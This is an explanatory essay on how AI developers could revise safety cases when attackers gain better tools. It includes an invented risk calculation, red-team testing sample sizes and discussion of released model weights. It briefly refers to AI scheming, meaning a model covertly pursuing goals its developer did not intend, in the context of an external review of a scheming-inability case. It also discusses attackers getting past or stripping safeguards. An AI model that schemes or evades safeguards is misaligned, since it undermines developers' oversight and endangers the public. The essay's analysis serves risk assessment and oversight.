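A developer can decide what will trigger a review of a safety case when it first writes the case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend). They recommended asking how long such a case stays valid. They also wanted developers to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it, because developers are building many of the abilities that could undermine it.

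The same idea applies to assumptions about attackers. If a developer assumes that only states can carry out a certain attack, it should start a review as soon as a criminal group succeeds at one. Regular reviews are still necessary to catch gradual improvement in attackers' abilities.

The developer has to begin interim measures before it finishes the analysis, because attackers may cause harm faster than it can notice and respond. It could require proof of identity for a risky feature, block more requests, or have staff review suspicious accounts. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising such responses before release.

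The developer should first re-run the calculation with only the original safeguards, even if it has already added interim measures. Otherwise it won't know how much risk the new attacker adds or how much the system's protection depends on the interim measures. It can then repeat the calculation with those measures included.

Outside review at this point would be valuable but slow. The six people who reviewed Google DeepMind's case each spent about a day a week on it for three months. A developer with a one-month deadline would therefore need reviewers who already know its case.

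Better filters may not be enough for a lasting remedy. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to cover earlier decisions too, such as training a model so that it learns less about dangerous weapons. Retraining will often take too long to replace interim measures, but it could give the next model a better starting point.

The test should then involve people who want to beat the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying testers for success and excluding anyone who owns shares in the developer. These precautions matter more after a revision, when the company probably wants to lift its restrictions quickly.

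### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 50 capable actors try to misuse a model each year. Each has a 0.02 chance of getting past the safeguards, and anyone who does has a 0.05 chance of then causing harm. The expected number of harmful events is

50 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.05 a year

That is one every twenty years on average. The developer's limit is 0.1 a year, so the model passes. New tools then make attackers five times as likely to get past the safeguards.

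| Situation | Chance of getting past safeguards | Expected harmful events a year | Limit of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original attacker | 0.02 | 0.05 | Met |
| New tools, same model and safeguards | 0.10 | 0.25 | Exceeded |
| New tools with interim measures | 0.03 | 0.075 | Met |

The calculation also helps set a deadline for the interim measures. Suppose the limit applies to the total over the year after the tools appear. If the measures start after one month, the expected total for that year is about 0.09. If they start after three months, it is about 0.12, which is over the limit even though the measures work as planned. To stay within the limit, the developer has about seven weeks to start them. If the limit instead applies to the level of risk at every moment, the developer exceeds it on the first day.

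As a lasting remedy, the developer could improve the safeguards until the chance of getting past them returns to 0.02, which would bring the total back to 0.05. It could get the same result without changing the safeguards by restricting access to 10 of the 50 actors, assuming identity checks stop the other 40 completely. Withdrawing the model would end the risk from this route, provided nobody had stolen the weights, but legitimate users would lose access too.

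### How uncertainty affects the decision

The example resembles Factor Analysis of Information Risk, a method of estimating cyber risk described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). The method combines how often attackers try, how vulnerable the target is and how much loss a successful attack would cause. The formula is simple, but a developer may have little idea what numbers to put into it.

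With the new tools and no interim measures, the total is two and a half times the limit. Halving any one of the three numbers would reduce the total to 0.125, which is still above the limit, so the decision to act is fairly robust. The decision to keep the model available under interim measures is much less robust. The table below shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Number | Best estimate with interim measures | Plausible range | Expected events a year | Limit reached at |
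| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capable actors | 50 | 30 to 80 | 0.045 to 0.12 | About 67 |
| Chance of getting past safeguards | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.125 | 0.04 |
| Chance of then causing harm | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.15 | About 0.067 |

Each range includes values that would keep the model within the limit and values that would not. The total is 0.012 if all three numbers are at the low end and 0.40 if all are at the high end. At 0.40, the developer would need to restrict or withdraw the model.

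The numbers may also rise together. Jackson and colleagues note that simpler risk models often treat factors as independent or only weakly related. Tools that make an attack easier could attract people who would not otherwise have tried one. If 20 more actors joined the original 50, the total would be 0.105 even with the interim measures, just over the limit.

Testing can narrow the range for the safeguards. Suppose the developer hires people who match the new attacker, and each makes one independent attempt. If the true chance of success were 0.04, the probability of all 74 testers failing would be less than 5%. Seventy-four failures would therefore be good evidence that the chance is lower than 0.04.

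But if the interim measures work as expected, about 3% of testers will succeed. The developer would then need about a thousand testers to show with similar confidence that the true success rate is below 4%, so building a much stronger safeguard may be cheaper than proving that a marginal one is good enough.

The chance of causing harm is harder to test, because nobody can carry out a real attack. The developer could use the high end of the range for that number and its best estimates for the others, which would bring the total to 0.15 and require it to restrict the model further. Clymer and colleagues warn that very cautious estimates risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. Deciding in advance which numbers to treat cautiously would at least keep the developer from choosing them later to get the answer it prefers.

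### How the procedure can go wrong

A developer can avoid most revisions by setting its triggers too high. Suppose it reviews the case only when the chance of getting past the safeguards reaches 0.10, and the chance rises to 0.09. The expected total is then 0.225, more than twice the limit, but no review begins. The limit allows a chance of at most 0.04, so the trigger should be lower than that. But with a trigger only slightly above the original 0.02, ordinary variation in test results will start so many reviews that staff may stop taking them seriously.

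Interim measures can become permanent because they make the problem look solved. The total is back under the limit, customers have adjusted, and the engineers have another model to release. Restricting access automatically at the deadline would give the developer a reason to finish the permanent fix. The developer could still postpone the deadline, and Goemans and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives not to shut down a model or withdraw it from the market. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August 2026, but that is easier than withdrawing a product that customers are using. Any extension should require approval from someone outside the team that sells the model, and should be recorded publicly.

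A developer can also change the standard, as a regulator can for a nuclear plant. If the limit were 0.3 events a year, the example model would meet it against the new attacker without new safeguards.

A developer may have a legitimate reason to change the limit. Buhl and colleagues gave an illustrative limit of less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A developer that adopted it might find that it could never gather enough evidence to show compliance. But that problem would have existed before attackers got better tools, so the developer should finish the revision under the old limit and propose a new one separately. Others can then tell whether the developer has improved the protection or lowered the standard.

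Even a developer with sensible triggers and a fixed limit could review its safety case only superficially. Lee and colleagues warn that continuous monitoring may produce more evidence than people can process, and that developers lack good tools for updating their arguments automatically. An overloaded team might replace the test results in a safety case without asking whether the argument still works, the kind of superficial review that Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety".

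### When the weights are already public

Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't withdraw the copies or stop people from removing the safeguards. In the worked example, the chance of getting past the safeguards would then be close to 1, and the expected total would be

50 × 1 × 0.05 = 2.5 a year

That is 25 times the limit. To meet the limit without safeguards, the chance that a capable actor then causes harm would have to fall from 0.05 to 0.002.

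Clymer and colleagues leave released weights out of their example, but they describe another possible argument, that society could become better at resisting the harm. For cyberattacks, defenders might use AI to find and fix weaknesses in important systems before attackers exploit them. This would depend on thousands of organisations that the developer doesn't control.

After a new threat appears, the developer could redo its safety case, warn governments, help defenders and hold back its next model. It could also stop offering the released model on its own servers, though this would do little about copies already released. None of these steps would restore the control it had before release.

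Goemans and colleagues therefore expect a case for a released model to need more foresight. Before publishing the weights, the developer should test the model without safeguards and after people have deliberately trained it to be more dangerous. As with stolen weights, the developer also has to forecast which attackers will exist during the period when the model could do serious harm.

If the developer can't make such a forecast with confidence, it could first offer the model only through its own servers. If it then discovered that it had underestimated attackers, it could still withdraw the model. But a trial without incident would not prove that releasing the weights was safe, because people with the weights can alter the model in ways that users of the hosted version can't.

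A developer might also argue that releasing its model adds little risk because similar models are already public. Clymer and colleagues' calculation supports this kind of argument because it subtracts the risk that would exist anyway. In the invented example, if earlier public models already accounted for 2.45 of the 2.5 expected events, a new model would add 0.05 and meet a limit of 0.1 on added risk. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so developers should publish the total risk as well as the increase.
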